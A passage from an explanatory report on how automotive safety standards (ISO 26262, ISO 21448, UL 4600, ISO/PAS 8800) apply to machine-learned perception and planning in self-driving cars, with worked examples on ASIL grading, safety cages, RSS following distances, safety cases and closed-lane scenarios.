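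There is also no comparison group. Conventional software sometimes needs a second recall too, and two cases from one company are too few to establish that learned behaviour needs one more often. We would also need to know the cause of each incident after the remedy, including whether the software had detected the closed lane or the stop arm, what it planned to do, and whether a trained network or a written rule determined its action. NHTSA's query is supposed to establish the causes of the later school-bus incidents, but the public may not learn them, since the agency is already keeping the number of incidents confidential.

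## Functional safety under ISO 26262 and whether it fits learned components

Waymo repaired its software after its cars had passed stopped school buses and entered closed lanes. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, first published in 2011, sets out how developers should find and remove dangerous malfunctions before a car goes on sale. Schildbach writes that it was developed for conventional cars with human drivers, and for systems such as airbags, stability control and emergency braking. It deals only with harm to people, so it doesn't cover malfunctions that damage only the car.

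### From a hazard to a grade

The team first describes one function of the vehicle, called an item. For automatic braking, the description covers what the function does, its limits and its connections to the rest of the car, but not the hardware or software inside. The team then lists the ways the item could malfunction, such as the brakes failing to engage, engaging too weakly or engaging for no reason. It considers each malfunction in different driving situations, because braking for no reason is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

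Each combination of malfunction and situation gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (drivers can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (avoiding it is difficult or impossible). If no rating is zero, their sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict development must be.

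| S + E + C | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that the company's normal engineering practice is enough. A zero on any scale also leads to QM. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 get QM and only one (S3, E4 and C3) gets ASIL D.

For example, a team might rate the hazard of unrequested hard braking on a motorway. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is very common, so the exposure is E4. The driver can override the brakes with the accelerator, as most drivers did in NHTSA's Tesla braking case. But the driver may not react in time, so the team might choose C2 for controllability. The sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which gives ASIL C.

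If the same car has no driver, nobody on board can override the brakes. The controllability rating rises to C3, which raises the sum to 10 and the grade to ASIL D, even if the braking software is identical. Schildbach expects the same for most hazards of automated vehicles, since the people inside may be unable to drive.

These ratings are judgements. A team that put more trust in the driver's reactions could give the supervised car C1 and therefore ASIL B. An ASIL also belongs to a particular hazard and the requirements that follow from it, so it reveals little about a product as a whole. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, warns that people use the term "ASIL" too readily without context.

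### Down to the code and back up

For each hazard, the team sets a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake harder than 3 m/s² on a motorway without a valid reason". Engineers then work out what the car needs to meet that goal. They might require that a second check confirm every hard-braking command, run on its own processor, and respond within 50 milliseconds. They keep breaking the requirements down until each applies to a specific piece of hardware or unit of code. Every requirement inherits the grade of the goal it serves, or the highest grade if it serves several goals.

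If two sufficiently independent parts can each satisfy a requirement alone, engineers can develop them to lower grades than a single part would need. The standard calls this use of redundancy ASIL decomposition.

The standard's numerical targets for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal are at most 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and at most 100 at ASIL B or C. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day drives 14.6 million hours a year. At the ASIL D limit, it would have one such failure about every seven years.

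Software has no failure-rate target of this kind, because code doesn't wear out. Developers instead have to show that they worked carefully enough for the grade. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, from coding rules to types of test. The standard strongly recommends more of them at higher grades. At ASIL C, for example, it strongly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced functions after an error. At ASIL D, it also strongly recommends an independent backup running in parallel.

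Verification then goes back up through the same levels. Engineers test each unit of code against its specification, then the combined units against the software design, and finally the vehicle against the safety goals. The V-model gets its name from diagrams that show the requirements descending on the left and the tests ascending on the right. The resulting safety case links every hazard to the code that addresses it and to the test results for that code.

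A developer can bypass this process for a component that has proved itself in use, but for ASIL D the incident rate must be below one per billion hours. The 4,000 robotaxis would have to drive for about 200 years without an incident to show that with 95% confidence. In practice, a developer of learned software has to go through the V-model or argue that parts of it don't apply.

### A pedestrian detector in the V-model

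The V-model assumes that engineers can write down what each part should do, trace each requirement to code that a reviewer can read, and measure how much of that code the tests exercise. The standard also assumes that harm comes from malfunction. None of these assumptions fits a learned pedestrian detector well.

Salay and Czarnecki examined how much of a pedestrian detector's behaviour engineers could specify. One sufficient condition is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this leaves out a wheelchair user or someone half hidden by a van. A necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but other objects, such as postboxes, also meet it. Most of the detector's difficult decisions involve objects that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The definitions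 also rely on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

Engineers can still specify some properties without defining a pedestrian. If F is the detector and g is a change to the image I that shouldn't matter, such as adding light snow or moving the person slightly to the right, then

F(g(I)) = F(I).

Testers can check this property on as many images as they like. But a detector that never detected anyone would pass, so the property is useful only alongside other requirements.

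Tracing requirements to code is harder still. For the braking rule, a reviewer can find the line that limits deceleration. For the requirement to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, the trail ends at a file of weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect on Part 6 by calculating the share of its verification and testing methods that engineers could still use:

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m).

C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 otherwise. R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. The result was averaged over the four ASILs.

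| What the component lacks | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| An implementation that people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

Each row covers the case where only one thing is missing. A neural network for detecting pedestrians both lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. Partial specifications could restore some of the lost methods.

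Test coverage is much less informative for neural networks than for ordinary code. In ordinary code, a rule might apply the brakes if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. Coverage tools can report that no test has run the braking branch, or that no test has shown that the speed condition affects the outcome. A typical detection network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty car park can execute nearly every statement. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, but a test set could activate every unit without including any wheelchair users.

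The assumption about malfunction is more debatable. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, by Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, treats a bad training set as a fault that causes a wrong output, and finds that the standard's existing failure analysis can handle wrong outputs. This works if someone mislabelled the images, but less well if the labels are correct, the training ran as planned and the detector still misses a person in a shiny rain cape, because engineers have no mistake to find and remove. ISO 21448 covers that case. The paper also points to harm without any malfunction, as when a driver stops paying attention because the assistance seems competent.

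### What the early studies found

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* assessed the 2011 edition of the standard. Its main evidence is a review of 75 software techniques in Part 6, 34 of which apply to individual units of code. The paper sorted these 34 by whether they work for a learned component as they are, need adapting, or don't apply. About 40% of them didn't apply, such as the rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no equivalent in a network. Error guessing, in which testers try inputs they suspect will cause trouble, works without changes. A code walk-through would need adapting.

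The 40% figure is easy to misread because many of the techniques that don't apply are specific to languages such as C. The researchers note that these techniques would also obstruct other mature styles of programming. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) read the same analysis as showing that developers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques. They add that this figure doesn't measure how well the techniques find the new kinds of failure.

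In another respect, the count is too favourable, because it assumes that developers use learning only inside individual units and connect them with ordinary code. In an end-to-end system, the internal structure emerges from training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the network on slightly different data. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki therefore recommended that the standard allow learning only at the component level. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo have since moved towards end-to-end systems, although Waymo has kept readable outputs between the parts of its system.

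As part of a Swedish project, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) held six workshops with automotive experts from a consortium that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, reviewed 64 papers, and surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, they concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that closing the gap would probably require new standards.

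The workshops produced mostly open questions. Participants didn't know what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or which measures of accuracy belonged in its requirements. They also asked whether a network's errors could count as hardware failures, so that the numerical targets for hardware would apply. A detector that misses a visible pedestrian in one frame in a million, running at ten frames a second with someone always in view, would make about 36 million errors in a billion hours, compared with the ASIL D limit of 10. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the next frame would correct most of the misses before they caused harm. A more basic problem is that hardware targets assume random failures, while a network that misses a person in one image will normally miss them every time it processes that image.

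Of the 49 survey respondents, 29 reported that their organisations found verifying learned features particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Borg and colleagues recruited the respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is good evidence that engineers were unsure what to do in 2017, but it can't establish whether following the standard made learned software any safer, because it didn't compare products.

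Both studies examined the first edition of ISO 26262, and a second followed in 2018. Later papers also find that safety standards fit learned components poorly. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (2022), Si, Krini and colleagues argued that existing standards still couldn't cover learned functions in highly automated cars. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) concludes that functional-safety standards have traditionally failed to address the distinctive features of learned software, and *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) finds the V-model too inflexible for such software.

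Si and colleagues proposed filling the gap with a reliability score for pedestrian detection, which would combine precision, recall and the accuracy of the detected position at different distances. Their work also shows how such a score can mislead. They take a detector with an average precision of 90.2%, require it to find a person in at least two of three frames, and calculate

3 · 0.902² · 0.098 + 0.902³ ≈ 97.3%.

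This treats average precision as the probability of a correct detection and ignores correlated errors, such as those that glare causes.

### Adapting the standard phase by phase

One reply to these criticisms is to keep the V-model and rewrite the requirements that don't fit learned components, as Salay and Czarnecki did for Part 6. Developers would first have to show that a function needs learning. Detecting any obstacle within 10 metres doesn't, in their view, because lidar or radar and ordinary signal processing can do it. Where learning is necessary, developers would replace the complete specification with the strongest partial one available and write requirements for the training and test data. The data would need more examples of riskier situations, to lower the error rate where errors do the most harm.

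Some of their other additions address weaknesses that researchers have found in learned driving. One is that every feature a network uses should be causally related to its output, which would rule out braking because the dashboard light is on. Another is that developers should analyse why a test passed, since a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

Radlak and colleagues, who work partly for the safety consultancy exida, extended this approach beyond Part 6. They start with the definition of the item and assign the learning-specific work to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, for example by putting data requirements in the software requirements. Their reasons are largely practical. Engineers know the standard, carmakers expect suppliers to follow it, and a learned component has to work with ordinary software and hardware that the standard already covers. A separate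 standard would also take years to negotiate and might contradict ISO 26262.

Adapting ISO 26262 for learned components gives developers a place to record their evidence, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Radlak and colleagues leave pass and fail criteria out of their proposal, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that many of their requirements depend on unfinished research. A team can document a plan to analyse why its detector passed a test but may have no reliable way to find out. The paperwork could look complete without the detector being any safer. HORIBA MIRA already notices a "tick box" mentality in how people apply the standard.

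The official revision has been slow. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported that the third edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, and expected publication in 2027. In June 2026, ISO still listed at least one part of the new edition as a working draft. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the new publication date. Until then, developers have to work with the 2018 edition and any adaptations they can justify.

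Even without changes, ISO 26262 covers much of a self-driving car. A perfect detector is useless if its power supply fails or the brakes don't respond. A memory error can alter a network's weights while the car is moving, and other software on the same computer can overwrite its data. The standard requires engineers either to develop all software on a shared computer to the highest safety grade that any of it needs, or to prove that one program can't disturb another, for instance by separating the programs' memory and monitoring their timing. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to the whole item and to every element except the AI model, which it handles under ISO/PAS 8800.

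That is reason enough not to discard ISO 26262 altogether, but it doesn't address Uber's crash in Tempe, where the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure.

### Safety cages and distance rules

A more ambitious response is to leave the network as it is and surround it with a simpler program. If that program can block every dangerous action, engineers can apply the full V-model to it and need to know much less about the network. This design can also use ASIL decomposition. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal in which the complex driving function needs only normal quality management, while a simple "safety cage" around it meets the higher grade.

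Safety cages differ in what they monitor. Borg and colleagues planned one that would check whether each camera image resembled the network's training data. If an image didn't, the cage would hand over to a "safe track" with no learned components, which might bring the car to a stop. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) argues that developers should make such a supervisor a safety requirement. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a cage with two monitors, one for the driving function and one for the situation around the car.

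A safety monitor that stops the car also creates a hazard. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) tests a pedestrian detector with a monitor that triggers emergency braking whenever it detects an anomaly, and scores the safety gained separately from the driving lost. If such a monitor raised a false alarm in one frame in 100,000, at ten frames a second the car would brake hard unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. On a motorway, unnecessary hard braking is the ASIL D hazard from the worked example. A monitor that protects pedestrians therefore has to meet strict limits on false alarms as well as on misses.

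Other monitors check the car's actions instead of its images. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known set of rules for this, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. RSS is meant to define a safe driving decision in a car whose hardware and software work correctly, which ISO 26262 doesn't do. It has rules for following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others cause.

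The rule for following another car shows how it works. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. It avoids a collision if the gap at the start is at least

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max),

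or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 5 and 8 m/s² for a, b_min and b_max, the gap has to be

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 ≈ 55 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must respond within half a second and then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It can't hit the car in front, because the formula allows for the worst case. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks, so the proof covers a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur in this direction of travel, and transferred the result to executable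 code.

The proof depends on the values it assumes, so the guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s². If engineers assume instead that the front car could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the required gap grows to 111 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep filling a gap that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because the values determine how much caution the public can expect.

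For a following car, this is better than testing a learned planner because the rule is short enough to inspect, engineers can trace it to a safety goal, and test coverage of its code is informative. The rule also works with any planner, including an end-to-end network.

### When the monitor shares the car's perception

The formula needs the gap to the car in front and that car's speed, which usually come from the same learned perception that the rest of the driving system uses. If perception overestimates the speed of the car in front by 3 m/s, the monitor calculates a safe gap of 43 metres instead of 55 and allows the vehicle to follow 12 metres too closely. If perception misses the car in front, the monitor has no gap to check. The monitor can stop a planner that ignores a pedestrian in the object list, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom perception failed to detect.

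Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the problem and propose redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect every object. They calculate that this would reduce the data needed to validate sensing from about a billion hours of driving to about 100,000. The reduction depends on the systems failing independently, but wet snow on both sensors can make them fail together.

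Much of the later work on formal guarantees does not address perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews such guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems and finds that they seldom specify their assumptions about perception and sensing well. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), for example, describes a filter that keeps a robot within a region it perceives as safe, but the guarantee holds only if that region is correct. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) omits sensing errors from its case studies and suggests adding a safety margin for them.

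*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) builds the margin into the proof. Developers write a "perception contract", which defines the real situations that could lie behind each output of the network. The car then acts on the most dangerous of them. If the network reports a gap of 50 metres and the contract allows an error of 5 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 45. This kind of margin can absorb a measurement error of a few metres, but not a missed pedestrian. The proof also holds only if the network stays within its contract, and showing that it does raises the original problem again, since it is a claim about a learned component in every situation the car might meet.

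The dependence on perception also weakens the argument from ASIL decomposition. The planner and the monitor can have lower ASILs only if they are sufficiently independent, but if both read the same object list and it omits a pedestrian, both will make the same mistake. Perception must therefore meet the high ASIL for that hazard, even though it is the part least suited to the V-model.

A monitor with its own source of information avoids some of this. Salay and Czarnecki suggest running a hand-written obstacle detector alongside the learned pedestrian detector, so that the car avoids any solid object in its path, regardless of the object's class. A similar monitor might have helped in the Tempe crash, because if it tracked objects by position alone, it would not have lost the woman's history when her classification changed. But the monitor would also have had to ignore plastic bags, steam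 and overhead signs, or the car would have kept braking for them.

Even a good obstacle detector can only prevent collisions with solid objects. The water on the road in San Antonio wasn't that kind of obstacle. The gap between two cones can be empty and still lead into a closed lane. A car can pass a stopped school bus at a safe distance from everything its sensors have detected, just before a child steps out from behind the bus.

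## Standards written for performance limits and for AI

A self-driving car that meets every requirement of ISO 26262 can still drive between two traffic cones into a closed lane, because the standard addresses malfunctions and no part of the car has malfunctioned. Three later documents are meant to cover such failures. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with functional insufficiencies. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) deals with the AI elements inside a car.

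A robotaxi might be travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) in the right-hand lane of a freeway when it approaches a stretch that a road crew has closed with a slanting line of cones. Crews had closed lanes this way in several of the places where Waymo's cars drove into work zones in 2026.

### ISO 21448 and its four kinds of scenario

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) applies to systems that rely on sensing their surroundings, and its introduction specifically identifies machine learning as an area where harm without faults is relevant. The standard notes that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but treats the two separately because they need different countermeasures. For instance, a code review can find a bug, but not a type of road closure that nobody considered.

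The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: clean, closely spaced cones in daylight, which the car avoids in tests | Area 2: dirty cones against a low sun, which the car drove between in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar type of barrel that the car would avoid anyway | Area 3: a gap where a lorry has knocked over four cones, which nobody thought to test |

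The same closure can belong in different areas for different cars, because whether it is hazardous depends on how the car responds. A software update can therefore move a scenario from one area to another.

The developer has to show that the remaining risk from both hazardous areas is acceptably low. For area 2, that usually means changing the car, and for area 3 it means searching for unknown scenarios and testing statistically. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not the risk. The risk is roughly

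R = Σ f_s · h_s · c_s,

where f_s is how often the car meets scenario s, h_s the chance that it behaves hazardously there, and c_s the expected harm when it does. A car that meets 1,000 closures at dusk each year and gets 1% of them wrong makes ten mistakes. Ten exotic closures that it meets once a year and always gets wrong add only ten more.

### From a triggering condition to a test

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the process clause by clause, which begins with defining the operational design domain and the intended driving behaviour. For the robotaxi, the developer would have to write down whether the domain includes freeways with temporary closures, and what the car should do when it meets one. The developer then lists hazards, such as hitting a worker in the closed lane, and sets an acceptance criterion for each, for example at most one entry into a closed lane per 100,000 closures.

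The team also needs to specify how far ahead the car must recognise the cones. If the car needs two seconds to confirm the closure and plan, and then brakes gently at 3 m/s², the distance at speed v is

d = 2v + v²/(2 · 3) = 58 + 140 ≈ 200 metres.

If an engineer wrote 100 metres here, the requirement itself would be an insufficiency of specification.

Triggering conditions turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour. According to *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), ISO 21448's definition also covers conditions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports on a project that sorted examples into five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, communications and interference, other road users, and the car's own behaviour.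 All five can matter at a lane closure. The sun may be low, the cones' reflective bands may be worn, or the closure data may be out of date. A lorry may hide the cones, or the car may change lanes so late that it has little time to detect them.

Engineers turn this list into tests. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) starts with the operational design domain and adds one triggering condition at a time, so that the cause of any failure is clear. But conditions also act together, and a list of 20 produces 20 single tests, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For an automatic braking function, the paper lists two opposite hazards: braking too late for an obstacle and braking for one that isn't there. The robotaxi likewise needs tests with cones standing harmlessly on the shoulder.

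The developer must also account for possible statistical dependence between triggering conditions and scenarios. Suppose the cone detector is weak at night, and 20% of the fleet's driving is at night. If road crews do 70% of their work at night, an estimate of nighttime cone encounters based on driving time alone will be too low by a factor of 3.5.

If the risk is too high, the developer can improve the system, restrict where it operates, hand control to someone else, or reduce misuse. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the realistic choices for cones are to recognize them better, avoid planned closures, or get help from remote staff. The team then retests the known scenarios and looks for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads or randomly varying the cones' positions in simulation. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the chosen rate, the team's vehicles would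 have to encounter about 300,000 closures without entering one.

The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues give examples of events that a monitoring system in the car could record, such as emergency reactions and unexpected takeovers by a driver. The robotaxi's developer might record every closure where the car braked hard or remote staff had to help. If the developer finds a new triggering condition in the recordings, such as cones blown over by the wind, the process starts again.

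### A safety case under UL 4600

ISO 21448 sets out a process for finding and reducing risks, while UL 4600 concentrates on the safety case, the argument that the finished vehicle is safe. UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added examples for self-driving trucks. The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to a driver-assistance product such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The UN rules that negotiators completed in 2026 also require a safety case.

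A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. A small one for the closed lane could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car enters at most one in 100,000 lanes closed by cones | It stays out if it recognises the closure in time, obeys it and acts safely when unsure | The three claims below |
| It recognises the closure at least 200 metres ahead | The tests represent the lighting, weather and cone layouts on its routes | Rates of missed and false closures under each condition |
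| It does not plan a path into a lane it has recognised as closed | A written rule rejects such paths, whatever the learned planner proposes | Code review, closed-loop simulation and track tests |
| When unsure, it slows down and gets help before reaching the cones | A low confidence score triggers a slowdown early enough to stop | Tests with partly hidden cones, and response times of remote staff |

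Writing the argument out makes its gaps easier to find. The third row doesn't help if perception misses the cones, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second and fourth rows. The fourth row works only if the confidence score falls when the network is wrong, and networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar objects. The table also leaves out closures without cones, such as a line of patrol cars holding back traffic.

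UL 4600 contains long lists of such topics, called prompt elements. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marks some as pitfalls. Developers have some freedom in how they support their claims. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard's voting draft required at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence for a claim about perception performance, but did not prescribe a test.

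### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600 requires the developer to keep checking the safety case against fleet data after the vehicle is released. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in that case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer must respond.

A lagging indicator counts harm or near misses that have already happened, such as entries into closed lanes. A leading indicator is meant to warn developers earlier, for example by counting closures that the car recognised less than 200 metres ahead. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, because the events they count are rare. If a fleet passes 500 closures a day and enters one in 100,000, it will enter one every 200 days on average. If it recognises one in 1,000 too late, the developer will get a warning about every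 two days.

A claim can be false even when its indicator is within the threshold. In this example, a count of late recognitions leaves out the closures that the car never recognised, which are the most dangerous. Ratiu and colleagues propose additional monitors, called meta-SPIs, for such gaps. One would report every loss the fleet suffered when no indicator for a lower-level claim had crossed its threshold. If the car entered a closed lane while every perception indicator was normal, the team would learn only afterwards that it was measuring the wrong things.

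The response can range from lower speeds and new map restrictions to grounding the whole fleet. Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers from the Volkswagen Group, describe their work as initial and don't test it on a fleet. They acknowledge that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss, and that engineers may not find its cause in time.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the cone detector

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that optimises an engine. The specification leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to the other standards, so the team would start from its 200-metre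 requirement and work out what this means for the cone detector.

The requirement has consequences for the training data. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a cone 70 centimetres tall at 200 metres is only

2,000 · 0.7/200 = 7 pixels

high. If the people who label the images have instructions to skip anything under 10 pixels, the data will contain no labelled cones at the distance that matters. ISO/PAS 8800 has a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance, which includes a safety analysis to find such problems. Each safety requirement should link to the data requirements that follow from it, and each data requirement should link back. An assessor could then trace the 200 metres to the labelling instructions and find the mistake.

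The document also covers the architecture around the network. For the cones, the team might add a road authority's list of closures as a second source. It would test the detector alone, then the AI system, and finally check whether that system meets its safety requirements in the car. This work supports an assurance argument for the AI system, which can become part of the larger safety case.

Sometimes the network can't meet a requirement. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that developers may then have to adjust the requirement, in consultation with the team responsible for the rest of the system. Suppose the detector works reliably only up to 150 metres. With the same two seconds and the same braking, the highest speed v from which the car can stop in time satisfies

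2v + v²/6 = 150,

which gives about 25 metres a second, or 55 mph. The team could relax the detection requirement if the car kept to 55 mph wherever a closure was possible. Relaxing it and leaving the speed at 65 mph would satisfy the new requirement on paper and make the car less safe.

Once the cars are on the road, the developer collects field data, evaluates new risks and decides whether to retrain the detector. A retrained detector must be validated and approved again before it goes back into the cars. The developer would have to watch for changes in the input as well as for failures, since a new style of cone or a different camera can make the old test results less relevant.

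The document states that it covers the principles of established machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which do most of the perception in self-driving cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) applies the document to large language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering. The paper finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models, partly because ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system acts on the values its designers intended.

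ISO has already begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. It has abandoned proposals for a two-part specification, and on 7 October it registered two projects for a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements, and later parts will cover specific methods such as machine learning. ISO is also revising ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, and the revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Developers will probably have to use the current versions for some time.

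### Hazards from components without a grade

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026) that developers too often assume a component can't be dangerous if ISO 26262 rates it only QM, the level below any ASIL. All four authors work for the chipmaker Qualcomm.

Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software has to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, and the software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and into another vehicle or an object.

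The paper first analyses this scenario under ISO 26262, rating unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which means QM, and the paper's risk table adds that the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable. Under ISO 21448, the severity and controllability ratings are the same. Because both are above zero, the developer has to assess the remaining risk, however rarely the situation occurs.

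The researchers then trace the hazard to a possible weakness in the learned component and derive nine requirements for it. The system should combine GPS, cameras and radar. If its confidence that the road is suitable falls below 0.80, it should alert the driver and begin a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds. Its map should be no more than a day old unless an offline copy passes a check.

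This is a good argument against using QM as a reason to skip the ISO 21448 analysis. A perception component can be wrong without malfunctioning, and a driver who trusts the car's offer is less likely to notice that the road is unsuitable. The same reasoning applies to the robotaxi, which could enter a work zone if its planner relied on a list of planned closures with missing entries, even though software that only imports those lists might look like a minor convenience.

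The evidence is thin, though. The paper refers to case studies but works through only one feature, and it reports no crashes or measurements. The QM result depends on the exposure rating, since E3 would have raised the sum to 7 and the grade to ASIL A. To show what a developer would do next, the paper also assumes that the remaining risk is too high. Almost any function that steers or brakes has some scenario with severity and controllability above zero, so the rule identifies components that need analysis but doesn't show which are dangerous.

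The paper's thresholds are illustrative and not fully consistent with each other. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system with exactly 99% accuracy would make 1,800 mistakes in ten hours. The paper's example overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one mistake in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. Meeting the target at that rate would require that no more than one mistake in 1,000 led to an undesired event, and the paper gives no evidence for that ratio.

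### Estimating what nobody has listed

Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, since a scenario leaves the area as soon as someone identifies it. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. But Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that it gives no way to measure the size of the hazardous set or how completely a set of tests covers the real world. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques didn't produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements. Techniques based on recorded data or optimisation concentrated on moving road users. Construction sites and road closures belong to a different layer of the scene, so a large library of generated scenarios could contain very few traffic cones.

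The difficulty is greatest if the danger comes from many rare scenarios instead of a few common ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them before release may then be economically infeasible. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios, and the car meets each of them once in 10 million kilometres. In a test of D kilometres, the share that a developer can expect to find is

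1 − exp(−D/10,000,000).

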